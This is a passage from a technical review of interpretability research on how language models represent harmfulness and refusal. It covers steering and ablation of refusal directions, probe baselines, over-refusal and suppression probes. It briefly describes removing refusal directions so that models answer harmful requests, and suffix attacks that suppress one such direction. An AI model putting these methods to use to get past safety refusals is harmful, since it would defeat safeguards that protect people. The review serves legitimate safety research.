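s(h) = cos(h, μ_RH) − cos(h, μ_AH)

The score is positive if h is more similar to the average for refused harmful requests and negative if it is more similar to the average for answered harmless ones. For example, if h has a cosine of 0.6 with the first average and 0.5 with the second, its score is 0.1. The model refused all the harmful requests in these two groups and answered all the harmless ones, so only the harmful requests it answered and the harmless ones it refused can show whether the score tracks harmfulness or refusal.

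| Group | Score if harmfulness matters more | Score if refusal matters more | Average found at the last instruction token | Average found at the last template token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, answered | Positive | Negative | Mostly positive | Negative |
| Harmless, refused | Negative | Positive | Mostly negative | Positive |

The pattern in the last column appeared in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also scored the tokens between the two positions and the two tokens before them. When they averaged the scores over the middle layers, both groups fell on the side that matched their harmfulness in all three models only at the last instruction token. They conclude that the models mainly encode harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the template.

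The word "mainly" matters because both positions may contain information about both harmfulness and refusal. If the vectors t for refusing and n for harmfulness from the earlier example are at right angles, an answered harmful request lies at a distance |t| from the refused harmful average and |n| from the answered harmless average. It is closer to the refused harmful average whenever n is longer than t, even if only slightly. The score uses cosines instead of distances, but the same reasoning applies approximately. The reversal between the two positions shows that the balance between harmfulness and refusal changes.

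Individual requests also vary a lot around these averages. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the score at the last instruction token. It flags a request as harmful if the score, averaged over all layers, is positive. The table gives its accuracy on the two informative groups.

| Model | Harmful but answered: correctly flagged | Harmless but refused: correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.9% | 100% |
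| Llama 3 8B | 59.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 54.6% | 91.6% |

In Llama 3 and Qwen2, the detector missed more than 40% of the harmful requests that the models answered. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold other than zero might work better. Still, these figures support a separate representation of harmfulness in those two models much less strongly than the group averages do.

The finding for refused harmless requests may not be general either. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that such requests overlap with the clusters of requests the model does not refuse. That resembles Zhao and colleagues' result at the last instruction token rather than their result at the last template token.

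### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last template token, both as differences in means. Adding the harmfulness direction at layer 9 raised Llama 3's refusal rate on harmless requests to 94%, and adding the refusal direction at layer 11 raised it to 100%. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction. Adding a direction should increase refusals whether it represents harmfulness or refusal, so the increase alone doesn't show which one it represents.

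The reply inversion task gives the two names opposite predictions, by making an affirmative answer the correct response to a harmful request. It has four steps:

1. Put a request into a sentence about the user. An example in the conference slides of Zhao and colleagues begins "User wants to make a cake".
2. Ask whether the prompt could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
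3. Check the model's normal answers. It should answer "No" for the cake and "Certainly" for a bomb.
4. Add or subtract one of the directions and ask again.

If a direction represents harmfulness, adding it to the cake request should change "No" to "Certainly". If it represents refusal, adding it should leave the answer at "No" or make "No" even more likely. The main results are for Qwen2:

| Intervention | Normal answer | With the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction |
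|---|---|---|---|
| Add the direction to a harmless request | "No" | Shifts to "Certainly" | Generally stays "No" |
| Subtract the direction from a harmful request | "Certainly" | Shifts to "No" | Generally stays "Certainly" |

Llama 3 behaved similarly, as did Qwen2 with two other versions of the question. Zhao and colleagues had to choose the wording to suit each model, because these small models sometimes responded to the original request instead of the question.

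The results are good evidence that the harmfulness direction represents harmfulness, or something close to it. The direction makes models refuse ordinary requests but answer "Certainly" in this task, and a direction that only prepared a negative reply could not do both.

The refusal direction is harder to interpret, because "No" is not a refusal in this task. A model that answers "No" has done what the user asked by judging the request safe. Zhao and colleagues count "No" as a refusal token and conclude that the direction mainly carries surface-level signals of refusal. Under a narrower reading, which they do not test separately, the direction may prepare the model to give a negative reply of any kind. Two of their other observations support this reading. Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests tends to produce "Certainly", even though the requests are still harmless. In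 the slides, adding it to the request about a bomb produces "No".

All the published versions of the question use "Certainly" as the answer for harmful requests, so they cannot distinguish a direction for refusal from one for negative replies. A version with neutral answers, such as "red" for harmful and "blue" for harmless, would help. A direction that only makes "No" or "Sorry" more likely should have little effect on which colour the model chooses.

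Zhao and colleagues also applied the two directions differently. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token, including the template tokens next to the answer. The refusal direction could therefore affect the answer more directly. When they restricted it to the earlier tokens in Qwen2, it had almost no effect. This supports the distinction between the two directions, though a direction computed at a template token may not work well at other tokens.

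The paper also reports a better-controlled experiment, in which only the read position varied. Zhao and colleagues computed the difference between harmful and harmless requests at several read positions, and applied each resulting direction to the same tokens before the question. The direction from the last instruction token was the most effective at turning "No" into "Certainly" in both Qwen2 and Llama 3. This shows that the read position affects what a direction does even when the labels stay the same.

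### What a cosine of 0.1 can show

In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, which Zhao and colleagues consider low. As a benchmark, they report that the refusal direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the activations of refused requests and −0.14 with those of answered requests. But these figures compare individual activations with a direction, while the 0.1 compares two directions taken from different tokens. To interpret it, one would need to know how similar two directions for the same concept would be at those tokens.

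They might not be very similar, since Noël's directions changed greatly when only the text around the task changed. The last instruction token and the last template token differ in more than their surrounding text. The first is part of the user's request, while the second is a fixed marker from which the model predicts the start of its reply. A low cosine similarity could result from the change of position, a real difference between harmfulness and refusal, or both.

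Reblitz-Richardson's measurements make this worry more concrete. At a template token just before the reply, the activations of four open models varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. At tokens within the text, the figure was more than 33 in the three models for which it was reported. In OLMo-3 7B, Reblitz-Richardson also tried to measure how much of a direction lay within a "moral subspace", a small set of directions that separate moral from neutral text. At the template token, even directions for moral content overlapped with this subspace less than the chance benchmark, so a low overlap there cannot show that a direction is unrelated to morality. Reblitz-Richardson therefore describes a right angle between content and decision as "architecturally favored" rather than surprising.

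The cosine expected by chance also depends on the token position. In OLMo-3's full activation space, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.012, so 0.1 would be high. In the narrow space at the template token, the 95th percentile for unrelated directions is 0.41, so 0.1 would be unremarkable. Zhao and colleagues measured their 0.1 in a different model, but these figures show that a cosine of 0.1 can't be interpreted without knowing the chance level for the space it was measured in.

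One way to avoid this problem is to take both directions from the same token. Reblitz-Richardson did this for refusal and for moral judgement, using a moral-judgement direction that separates being about to approve of something from being about to disapprove. The cos similarities between the two directions were 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.32 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.08 in Llama 3.1 8B, all below the 95th percentile for unrelated directions. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the OLMo-3 and Llama results as active separation, but they don't establish this, since unrelated directions would usually fall below the same threshold. The comparison also uses a judgement the model is about to express, which is different from the harmfulness of a request.

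Two directions at right angles can still be causally connected if one part of the model uses the first to produce the second. Reblitz-Richardson tested for this in OLMo-3 by swapping parts of the activations between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs. Swapping a single harm direction changed refusal about as much as swapping the whole moral subspace. About three quarters of the causal input to refusal came from outside that subspace. Harmfulness therefore seems to be one input to the decision to refuse, which would explain why adding a harmfulness direction can make a model refuse. This result comes from one model, and a similar test on Llama suggested that Llama's refusals draw on broader moral content.

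*HARC* (2026) used the same two read positions as Zhao and colleagues and found that the directions diverged most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. It reports a similar structure in five model families, so the result is unlikely to be peculiar to three models. But a comparison across the same two positions can't show how much of the divergence comes from the positions themselves.

### Differences in wording

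The four groups of requests also differ in style because they come from different collections. AdvBench contains many commands, such as to create a guide or develop a strategy, while the XSTest examples that Zhao and colleagues print are questions. The answered harmless group included the XSTest questions that the models had answered, so a refused XSTest question could resemble that group because of its phrasing, whether or not the model recognised it as harmless. Phrasing could matter most at the last instruction token, which may be a question mark in one request and a noun in another, whereas the last template token is the same for every request.

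The XSTest questions contain words like "kill" and "strangle", so a probe that detected only such words should give them a high harmfulness score. On average, however, they scored as harmless at the last instruction token, so the score there depends on more than alarming words.

The two averages may also come from partly different sets of answered harmful requests. According to the paper's appendix, Zhao and colleagues searched for these requests separately at each read position. For the last instruction token, they could use requests that a model answers when the template tokens are missing, which include many from AdvBench. For the last template token, they needed Sorry-Bench. An AdvBench request that a model answers would resemble the AdvBench requests that it refuses, which would produce a positive score at the instruction token. This could help explain why, in Llama 3 and Qwen2, the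 detector did so much worse on answered Sorry-Bench requests than the averages suggest.

Zhao and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids the problem by changing the model instead of the prompts. They fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant replies. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the scores for those requests at the last instruction token hardly changed. The requests were the same before and after training, so their wording cannot explain the result. This is the paper's clearest evidence that the score at that position does not simply follow the model's decision.

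The same experiment also complicates the "refusal" label at the last template token. After the extra training, Zhao and colleagues computed a new difference in means at that token between harmful and harmless requests, using only requests that the models answered. Because neither group contained refusals, a direction for the decision to refuse should have cancelled out. Yet adding the new direction to harmless requests still produced high refusal rates. Either a representation of harmfulness at that token is enough to trigger a refusal, or the retrained models still computed a signal to refuse and then overrode it. Under both explanations, the token's activations encode more than the final decision.

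Siu and colleagues, whose work Zhao and colleagues cite, found evidence to the contrary. They also held the decision constant, by comparing refused harmful requests with refused harmless ones at the last template token. The resulting direction did not reliably cause refusals, which suggests that harmfulness alone has little influence at that position. The two comparisons used different models and prompts, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

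### A nearly untrained model as a baseline

A probe can separate harmful from harmless requests even if the model has no understanding of harm. Maruyama and Pace showed this using 39 of the training checkpoints released for OLMo 3 7B, from the randomly initialised network to the finished chat model. They took harmful prompts from BeaverTails and divided them into seven categories, such as violence, financial crime and privacy violation, with up to 1,000 training prompts in each. For each category and checkpoint, they computed the difference between the mean layer 15 activations on the harmful prompts and on harmless prompts from Alpaca, then tested this direction on about 150 held-out prompts.

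The probes had an AUROC of about 0.9 or higher at the earliest checkpoints, including the network near initialisation. Such a network has learned essentially nothing about language or harm, but it assigns each word its own vector, and even random attention blocks mix the vectors of earlier words into later activations. If "steal" and "weapon" are common in one set and rare in the other, the sets' average activations will differ, and a linear probe can separate the sets by adding up the evidence from individual words.

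To test this explanation, Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary but the same meaning. On the rewritten prompts, the AUROC was only about 0.6 to 0.8 at early checkpoints, rose unevenly during training, and was high in the finished chat model. This suggests that the trained model had learned something about harm that did not depend on particular words. The original prompts could not reveal this learning because the AUROC on them stayed near its ceiling throughout training.

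In a second test, Maruyama and Pace kept the structure of harmful prompts but replaced the harmful content with something innocent. With these as the harmless examples, the AUROC at initialisation was about 0.5 to 0.7, close to chance. When the harmless examples had also been rephrased, the AUROC rose again at early checkpoints because the two sets differed in style. They also tried random labels, much like Hewitt and Liang's control task. The average AUROC over 20 runs was 0.51, but individual runs at later checkpoints could score well above or below chance.

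Maruyama and Pace's post is a small study of one model, which they present as a starting point for further work. A notice on the post says that LessWrong's automatic filter rejected it. But *False Sense of Security* (2025), whose prompts they reused, supports the post's main point. In one of that paper's tests, the probes were 99% to 100% accurate on four sets of original prompts but only 18% to 37% accurate on versions with the harmful content removed, most of which were misclassified as malicious. The paper attributes these errors to the probes' reliance on instruction format and trigger words.

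An untrained model is a useful baseline because it shows how much of a probe's score the wording of the prompts can explain. An AUROC of 0.99 in a trained model means little if the untrained model scores 0.95 on the same examples. The baseline can't show whether the remaining difference reflects harmfulness or refusal, so the four-group comparison is still needed. Zhao and colleagues' clusters would be more convincing with the same check, especially at the last instruction token.

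Their results suggest that "harmfulness" is too broad a name for the direction at that token. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 detector caught only 21.5% of the sexual content, and adding a few examples from the same category raised this to 94.1%. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other kinds of harm. The average for the equivalent refusal direction was 0.89, so refusal looks like the more uniform concept, at least when all the refused requests are harmful, as they were here. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the refusal direction also changes with the reason for refusing.

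## Refusal probes and the reason or wording of a refusal

A chat model may decline a request because it is dangerous, asks for something the model can't do, or leaves out something essential, or because an operator has told the model to decline everything. Even apart from harmfulness, then, "refusal" might not name a single process. The model could make one decision to refuse, with the reason changing only the wording of the reply, or several mechanisms could produce similar replies. If there is one decision, removing its direction should stop refusals of every kind, whereas removing one of several mechanisms should leave the others working.

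### Two ways to hold harmfulness constant

A researcher can compare refused and answered requests within a set of only harmful requests or only harmless ones. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses harmful requests for both the refused and answered groups, to reduce the influence of harmful content on its refusal direction. If refusing added the same vector t to the activations for every request, as in the additive example, the harmful-only and harmless-only comparisons would give the same direction.

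Joad, Hawasly and colleagues made both comparisons, one with harmful requests and one with harmless requests, in an appendix to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, using Gemma 2 9B's activations at a template token just before the reply. The two resulting directions had an average cosine of only 0.28. Sampling noise does not explain the low value, because directions rebuilt from different samples had average cosines of 0.86 for the harmful requests and 0.77 for the harmless ones. The direction from harmless requests also had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the usual refusal direction, which subtracts activations on answered harmless requests from those on refused harmful ones.

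Refusing a harmful request and refusing a harmless one therefore look quite different at that token. The two comparisons may also have different confounds. Harmful requests that a model answers may be milder or better disguised than those it refuses, while harmless requests that it refuses may contain alarming words. Controlling for harmfulness does not remove these differences.

### Eleven sets of prompts

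The main experiment by Joad and colleagues covers more reasons for refusing. They used 11 sets of prompts that call for something other than a straightforward answer, drawn from Sorry-Bench, XSTest, the moderation dataset WildGuardMix, and CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply fulfil. For each set, they computed a direction as the difference in means between 32 of its prompts and 32 benign ones. The table groups the sets by reason and compares their directions in Gemma with the direction from WildGuardMix, the general safety set.

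| Reason for declining | Sets | Cosine with the general safety direction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety or content policy | General safety, a second safety set, hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics, unqualified advice | 0.51 to 0.73 (the five other sets) |
| Missing capability | Unsupported requests, requests that treat the model as a person | 0.30 and 0.23 |
| Missing information | Incomplete requests, requests with no determinate answer | 0.13 and 0.31 |
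| Over-refusal | XSTest | 0.63 |

Across all pairs of sets, cosines were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Directions rebuilt from separate prompts of the same category had average cosines above 0.95, so the differences between sets are not sampling noise. These differences would also affect a probe, because with a cosine of 0.23, moving from the average benign prompt to the average prompt that treats the model as a person raises the general safety score by only 23% of the distance moved.

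The typical cosine could arise even if the sets share no refusal component, because all of them except XSTest used the same pool of benign prompts. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average activations of two refused sets, and b the average of the benign prompts. If these three points are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the directions a₁ − b and a₂ − b meet at 60 degrees and their cosine is 0.5. Values well above or below 0.5, such as the 0.92 between hate speech and crime, are more informative.

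The "over-refusal" label is also doubtful. The main text describes this set as harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse, but according to the appendix, its refused side comes from XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts and its benign side from the 250 safe ones. The direction would then contrast unsafe with safe requests, which would explain its cosine of 0.63 with the general safety direction. The label better fits the direction from refused harmless requests, whose cosine is about 0.10.

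### Checking for topic

The sets also differ in subject matter, so their directions might reflect topics instead of reasons for refusing. Joad and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they had a language model label the topic of every prompt meant to be refused, without telling it which set the prompt came from, and merged the labels into 18 topics. The largest, violence and weapons, accounted for 12% of the prompts. Politics and law appeared in all 11 sets, and technology and health each appeared in ten.

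Topic therefore cannot cleanly separate the sets. It can still contribute to the differences between directions, because a difference in means depends on how common each topic is, and those proportions differ between sets. Joad and colleagues claim only that topic alone cannot account for the geometry, and this check supports that claim.

In the second test, a language model rewrote the 32 prompts used to build a direction, keeping the topic but changing the reason for refusing. For example, a harmful question might become a request on the same subject that a language model can't carry out. Joad and colleagues rebuilt the direction from the rewritten prompts and added it to Gemma's activations on 50 harmful prompts. They then counted how many replies gave the new reason.

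| Change made by the rewriting | Replies giving the new reason, without steering | With the rebuilt direction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety to missing capability | 6 | 26 |
| Safety to missing information | 14 | 11 |
| Safety to unsupported medium | 6 | 5 |
| Missing information to safety | 26 | 33 |
| Missing capability to safety | 26 | 31 |
| Unsupported medium to safety | 26 | 30 |

Only the first change had a large effect. Joad and colleagues suggest that a plainly harmful request still gets a safety refusal however someone rewrites it, which could explain the two failures. They conclude that the directions primarily track the reason for refusing, but the table does not support so strong a claim. It compares the results with an unsteered model and does not show how the original direction would have affected the same 50 prompts. The gains of four to seven replies in the last three rows could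 therefore come from adding any refusal direction.

### Adding any direction produces refusals

Joad and colleagues next added each of the 11 directions to three models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. They tested the models on 200 prompts, split equally among harmful requests that the model normally refused, harmful ones it answered, harmless ones it refused and harmless ones it answered. A perfect intervention would make the model refuse all the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones.

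Steering with nearly every direction made the models refuse almost everything. Gemma's refusals rose from half to 92–100% of harmful requests, and from half to 93–100% of harmless requests, depending on the direction. Joad and colleagues liken steering to a single control knob. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen's refusal rates almost unchanged.

These rates are nearly identical partly because of a ceiling. When a model refuses everything, we can't tell whether one direction has a stronger effect than another. At 60% of full strength, Gemma still refused anywhere from 47% to 100% of harmless requests, depending on the direction. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the directions remain distinguishable at moderate strengths. Both readings predict the result at full strength, since pushing any one of several mechanisms with a common output hard enough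 would also lead to universal refusal.

The replies differed more in the reasons they gave. Joad and colleagues steered each model on 25 harmful prompts that it already refused, and a language model classified the new replies. With either missing-capability direction, every reply from Gemma cited the model's nature or lack of ability. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% cited a lack of understanding. The pattern was weaker in the other models. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, safety was still the most common explanation in both Llama (48%) and Qwen (64%).

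### Some refusals survive ablation

Ablation is a better test of whether refusals depend on a shared component. Joad and colleagues removed one safety-derived direction and tested the models on 47 prompts per set, all of which Gemma normally refused. Gemma then refused 0% to 15% of the prompts in the safety sets, but 34% to 45% in the four sets about missing capability or information. Llama and Qwen still refused about 30% to 50% of the prompts in most of those four sets, but only 11% and 15% of the incomplete requests.

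Gemma's results partly support both readings. When the safety direction was removed, more than half of its refusals on the four sets disappeared, so they did not depend wholly on a separate mechanism, but the rest remained. The figures for Llama and Qwen are harder to interpret because the prompts were chosen based on Gemma's behavior, and the other two models may not have refused all of them even before the removal.

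The outcome also depends heavily on how a researcher builds the direction. In another test on Gemma, Joad and colleagues removed the direction from each of the 11 sets in turn. Removing the crime direction stopped 14.1% of refusals, and removing any of the other ten stopped at most 3.1%, even though adding any of the 11 could make Gemma refuse almost everything. Removing the direction from the general safety set stopped 1.8%, while removing a second direction, also built from 32 harmful and 32 benign WildGuardMix prompts, stopped 75.8%. The prompts for the first direction were selected using Gemma's own replies, and those for the second using the dataset's refusal labels. If directions built in such similar ways can have such different effects, failing to stop refusals by removing one is weak evidence for a separate mechanism.

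Joad and colleagues also built directions from a mixture of all 11 sets, and argue from their broad effects that refusals share a core. The best of these directions stopped an average of 79% of Gemma's refusals, with 96% for the safety sets and 35% for the sets about missing capability or information. The Qwen results support a shared core less strongly than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports 87% for a mixed direction, but according to the appendix, that figure comes from a direction built from WildGuardMix alone. Qwen's mixed directions averaged between 27% and 51%.

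Refusals made on instruction depend even less on the safety direction. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B to refuse every request, then asked harmless questions. Removing the direction found by contrasting harmful and harmless requests stopped most ordinary safety refusals but had little effect on the instructed ones. The models may follow this instruction much as they would one to write in French, without any judgement about safety. This is strong evidence that a model can refuse without using the usual refusal direction. However, Wang and colleagues removed the direction only in the middle third of the layers, so later layers could have rebuilt it.

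Wang and colleagues also looked for directions that control instructed refusals, and found that even five together were not enough to do so. Removing them did little in Llama and damaged the coherence of the replies in Qwen. They had found their safety directions by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests, but for these they appended a refusing or helpful reply to each question and read the activations at the last token. Any refusal is already in the text by then, so the directions may reflect its presence instead of a decision to refuse.

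### Shared features with changing labels

To explain why different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent an activation using a few features from a large learned collection. For each of the 11 sets, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. At layer 20 of Gemma, 893 features appeared in the top 1,000 for every set, and they describe these as a common core of refusal features. Other features appeared in only one or a few sets and matched particular styles, such as legal disclaimers.

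The size of that core is uncertain. The autoencoder activates only about 91 features per token at this layer, so a list of 1,000 may include many that rarely or never fire at the token in question. Their activations would barely differ between refused and answered prompts, which could put them in all 11 lists. Steering with only the ten highest-ranked features from each set provides better evidence. In Gemma, this raised refusals of harmful requests from 50% to between 71% and 100%, while random groups of features had much weaker effects.

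The features also raise the naming problem. Joad and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from the prompts that activated it most. It described feature 550 as responding to requests for communications that harm the public when given prompts from the combined data, but to requests for output in an unsupported medium, such as an image, when given CoCoNot prompts. A feature common to refusals for different reasons might represent refusal itself or something else that those prompts share.

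### Changing the wording of an existing refusal

If the reason affects only the wording, a researcher should be able to change the wording without changing the decision. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested this on Gemma 2 9B, using questions about its system prompt and hidden rules that the model already declines to answer. They took the difference in means between ten harmful requests, such as instructions for making sarin, and ten factual questions. They added this direction at layer 20, on the last token before the reply.

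The experiment measured how often replies used safety vocabulary, using a list of 22 patterns that covered words such as "dangerous" and "illegal". At a strength of 1, the added vector was as long as the natural gap between the harmful and factual prompts along the direction.

| Strength | Safety vocabulary per 100 tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 |
| 0.5 | 3.95 |
| 1 | 7.11 |
| 1.5 | 9.50 |
| 2 | 10.37 |
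| Random directions, 0.5 to 2 | 1.13 to 2.16 |

Replies were roughly 50 tokens long, so matches rose from about one per reply to five. At the start, half of the replies had no matches, and a single reply accounted for much of the average. At full strength, all ten replies had at least 3.8 matches per 100 tokens. The refusal rate stayed above 80%.

The random directions had the same length as the real one, so they show that a push of that size alone does not fill replies with safety vocabulary. But in a space of several thousand dimensions, a random direction is nearly at a right angle to almost any concept the model represents, so the control cannot show whether the harmful-content direction carries wording, a judgement of danger or both. The steered replies warned that the requested information could harm others, which the model might also write if it had judged the question dangerous. In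 a related test, increasing the activity of harm-related features led Gemma to call learning Spanish "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor", which reads like a mistaken judgement and not just a change of vocabulary.

The decision to refuse was also not perfectly fixed, because the refusal classifier counted deflections as refusals. In one case, Gemma first deflected a request for its safety guidelines by introducing itself, then replied under steering that it could not fulfil the request. The second reply is a clearer refusal rather than the same refusal in different words. Because the vocabulary list includes phrases such as "I cannot provide", a shift from deflecting to refusing would raise the count. Khindkar and Povarova acknowledge that part of the effect is a move towards formulaic refusals, and suggest human or language-model ratings as a check.

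In the reverse test, they added a direction from the system-prompt questions to ten harmful requests. Phrases such as "as an AI" rose only from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens, compared with 0.22 with random directions. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the harmful-content direction had a similar effect on safety vocabulary, over a narrower range of strengths, but the reverse effect did not clearly recur. The tests used few prompts and a single model family, so the asymmetry may not hold elsewhere.

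### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions without averaging two sets of prompts. They started with a random vector and adjusted it so that adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it would make the model answer harmful ones without changing its replies to harmless ones.

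Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for several perpendicular vectors at once, requiring every mixture of them with non-negative weights to work as a refusal direction. Such a set of mixtures is called a concept cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, though the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as dimensions were added.

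Perpendicular directions need not act independently. If v has length 1 and is at right angles to r, removing v from an activation h leaves its score along r unchanged:

r·(h − (v·h)v) = r·h − (v·h)(r·v) = r·h.

This holds only at the layer where the removal happens. The next layer computes new outputs from the altered activation, and these can have a different component along r. Wollschläger and colleagues, for example, found a refusal direction perpendicular to the usual difference-in-means direction, and removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

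They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer examined. A search with this requirement found several refusal directions. Removing any one of them made models answer harmful requests more often than removing random vectors did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the usual refusal direction.

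This is evidence that there are several ways to interfere with refusal, but not necessarily that the model makes several decisions. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all the directions for the same target replies, which they acknowledge may limit how distinct the mechanisms are. They also generated those replies, both refusals and harmful answers, by adding or removing the usual direction. Two directions can pass the independence test and still feed into one later decision, since the test measures only their effects on each other. The model also may not normally use a direction that was found by its effect on the output. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore optimised suffixes that suppressed one of the independent directions when added to harmful prompts, and 36% of these attacks succeeded. This shows that text can affect that direction, but it is not yet known whether ordinary requests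 do.

### Separate circuits or a shared last stage

Khindkar and Povarova tested whether a model refuses harmful requests and system-prompt questions through separate circuits or through two detectors that feed a shared refusing stage. They ablated 250 sparse-autoencoder features associated with either harmful requests or system-prompt questions. At layer 20, ablating the harm features lowered refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of system-prompt questions at 100%. Ablating the system-prompt features lowered refusals of system-prompt questions from 100% to 35% and refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 95%.

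The separation is less clean than those rates imply. As scored by a language-model judge, removing the system-prompt features cut formal refusals of those questions from 65% to 40% but raised deflections from 35% to 50%. Gemma still avoided answering 90% of the time, so the intervention mostly changed how it declined.

Khindkar and Povarova repeated the ablations at layers 9 and 31. Removing the harm features had almost no effect on harmful requests at layer 9 but a clear effect at layers 20 and 31, while removing the system-prompt features had modest effects on system-prompt questions at all three layers. They think this difference favours separate circuits. At layer 31, however, removing the harm features also increased compliance with system-prompt questions by 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 5 (95% interval 0.05 to 1.35). The leading harm features at that layer responded to apologies and safety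 warnings. A shared stage that composes refusals late in the model would explain this overlap better than two circuits that stay separate to the end.

Different reasons for refusing probably act through partly separate mechanisms that converge before the model writes its reply. Instructed refusals survive removal of the safety direction, so a single decision along that direction cannot account for all refusals. The mechanisms are not wholly separate, though, because the same kind of ablation stops more than half of Gemma's refusals over missing capability or information. It is still unclear where the mechanisms converge and whether a probe trained on safety refusals would detect refusals for other reasons.

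## Suppression probes and instructions not to mention something

A refusal seldom shows what the model would otherwise have written. Researchers can study withholding more directly by giving a model an ordinary task and forbidding one topic, as in "Describe an arctic environment. Do not mention white bear." The example comes from psychology, where Daniel Wegner and colleagues reported in 1987 that telling people not to think about a white bear can make the thought more prominent. If a language model leaves the bear out of its description, its activations might show whether the concept was inactive, or active but held back.

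Besides calling for inhibition, the instruction not to mention a white bear adds the words "white bear" to the prompt and gives the model a rule to follow throughout its reply. It may also conflict with the task, since a description of the Arctic could easily include a polar bear. A high score after the instruction could reflect the words, the rule or the conflict, even if the model was never going to mention a bear.

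The word's absence from the reply is also weak evidence that the model inhibited it. *Don't Say It!* (2026), a study of the guessing game Taboo, compares three ways of keeping a model from using certain words: telling it in the prompt, blocking the words' tokens during generation, and editing its internal representations. Blocked tokens can't appear however probable the model makes them, so a text can lack a word even when the model did nothing to inhibit it.

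### Five versions of one prompt

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 17 concepts, including white bears, knives and passwords. They wrote 136 contexts for these concepts, each in five versions.

| Condition | Sentence added to "Describe an arctic environment." | Names the bear? | Forbids something? |
|---|---|---|---|
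| Absent | None | No | No |
| Direct mention | "Include white bear in the description." | Yes | No |
| Direct suppression | "Do not mention white bear." | Yes | Yes |
| Indirect suppression | "Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions." | Only by description | Yes |
| Unrelated suppression | "Do not mention flowers." | No | Yes |

The direct suppression prompt names the bear and tells the model to leave it out, while the absent prompt does neither. The direct mention prompt also names the bear but asks the model to include it. No prompt names the bear without giving one of these instructions, so the design can't isolate the effect of the words alone.

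For each concept and layer, Ramnauth and Scassellati trained a logistic probe to separate sentences about the concept, such as "The white bear walked across the frozen landscape", from similar sentences without it. The probe gives a score from 0 to 1. The training sentences contained no prohibitions, so the probe detects the concept, not the act of suppressing it. The paper defines "suppression salience" as the difference between the probe's average scores on suppression and absent prompts.

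### Which tokens the score comes from

Ramnauth and Scassellati took the activation in three ways: from the last token, from the average of all tokens, and from the tokens associated with the concept. The table gives the average scores at the layer where direct suppression differed most from the absent condition.

| Tokens | Layer | Absent | Direct suppression | Direct mention | Suppression minus absent |
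|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 3 | 0.389 | 0.667 | 0.366 | 0.278 |
| Average of all tokens | 1 | 0.160 | 0.792 | 0.761 | 0.632 |
| Concept tokens | 4 | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.873 | 0.810 |

The differences grow as the forbidden words make up more of the reading. With average pooling, the score before the logistic function is

w·h̄ + b = (w·h₁ + … + w·hₘ)/m + b,

where m is the number of tokens. Suppose that each word is one token, that "white" and "bear" each contribute c to the sum, and that the other words contribute nothing. The nine-word suppression prompt then gains 2c/9 just from naming the bear. The ten-word mention prompt gains 2c/10, which could be part of the reason why it scores slightly lower. The word "not" can affect the result only by changing the activations of the words after it.

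The researchers recorded 33 levels for a model with 32 layers, so layer 0 is apparently the input embedding, before the model has combined any words. At that level, the concept tokens already score 0.802 under both direct suppression and direct mention, against 0.219 for absent prompts. The model can't have registered the prohibition yet, so the gap of 0.583 reflects vocabulary. Absent prompts also have no words naming the bear to take a reading from, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the others.

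Indirect suppression was meant to avoid this problem by not naming the concept. It still raised scores under every pooling method, and Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that overlapping words can't fully explain this. However, their example of an indirect description includes "white" and "arctic", which also appear in their list of names for the bear. In Mistral 7B, the largest effect of indirect suppression (0.526 with average pooling) came at layer 0, where only the words could have produced it. In Gemma 7B, the largest effect came at the last layer, so it could more plausibly reflect a representation of the concept itself.

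### Persistence, attenuation or rebound

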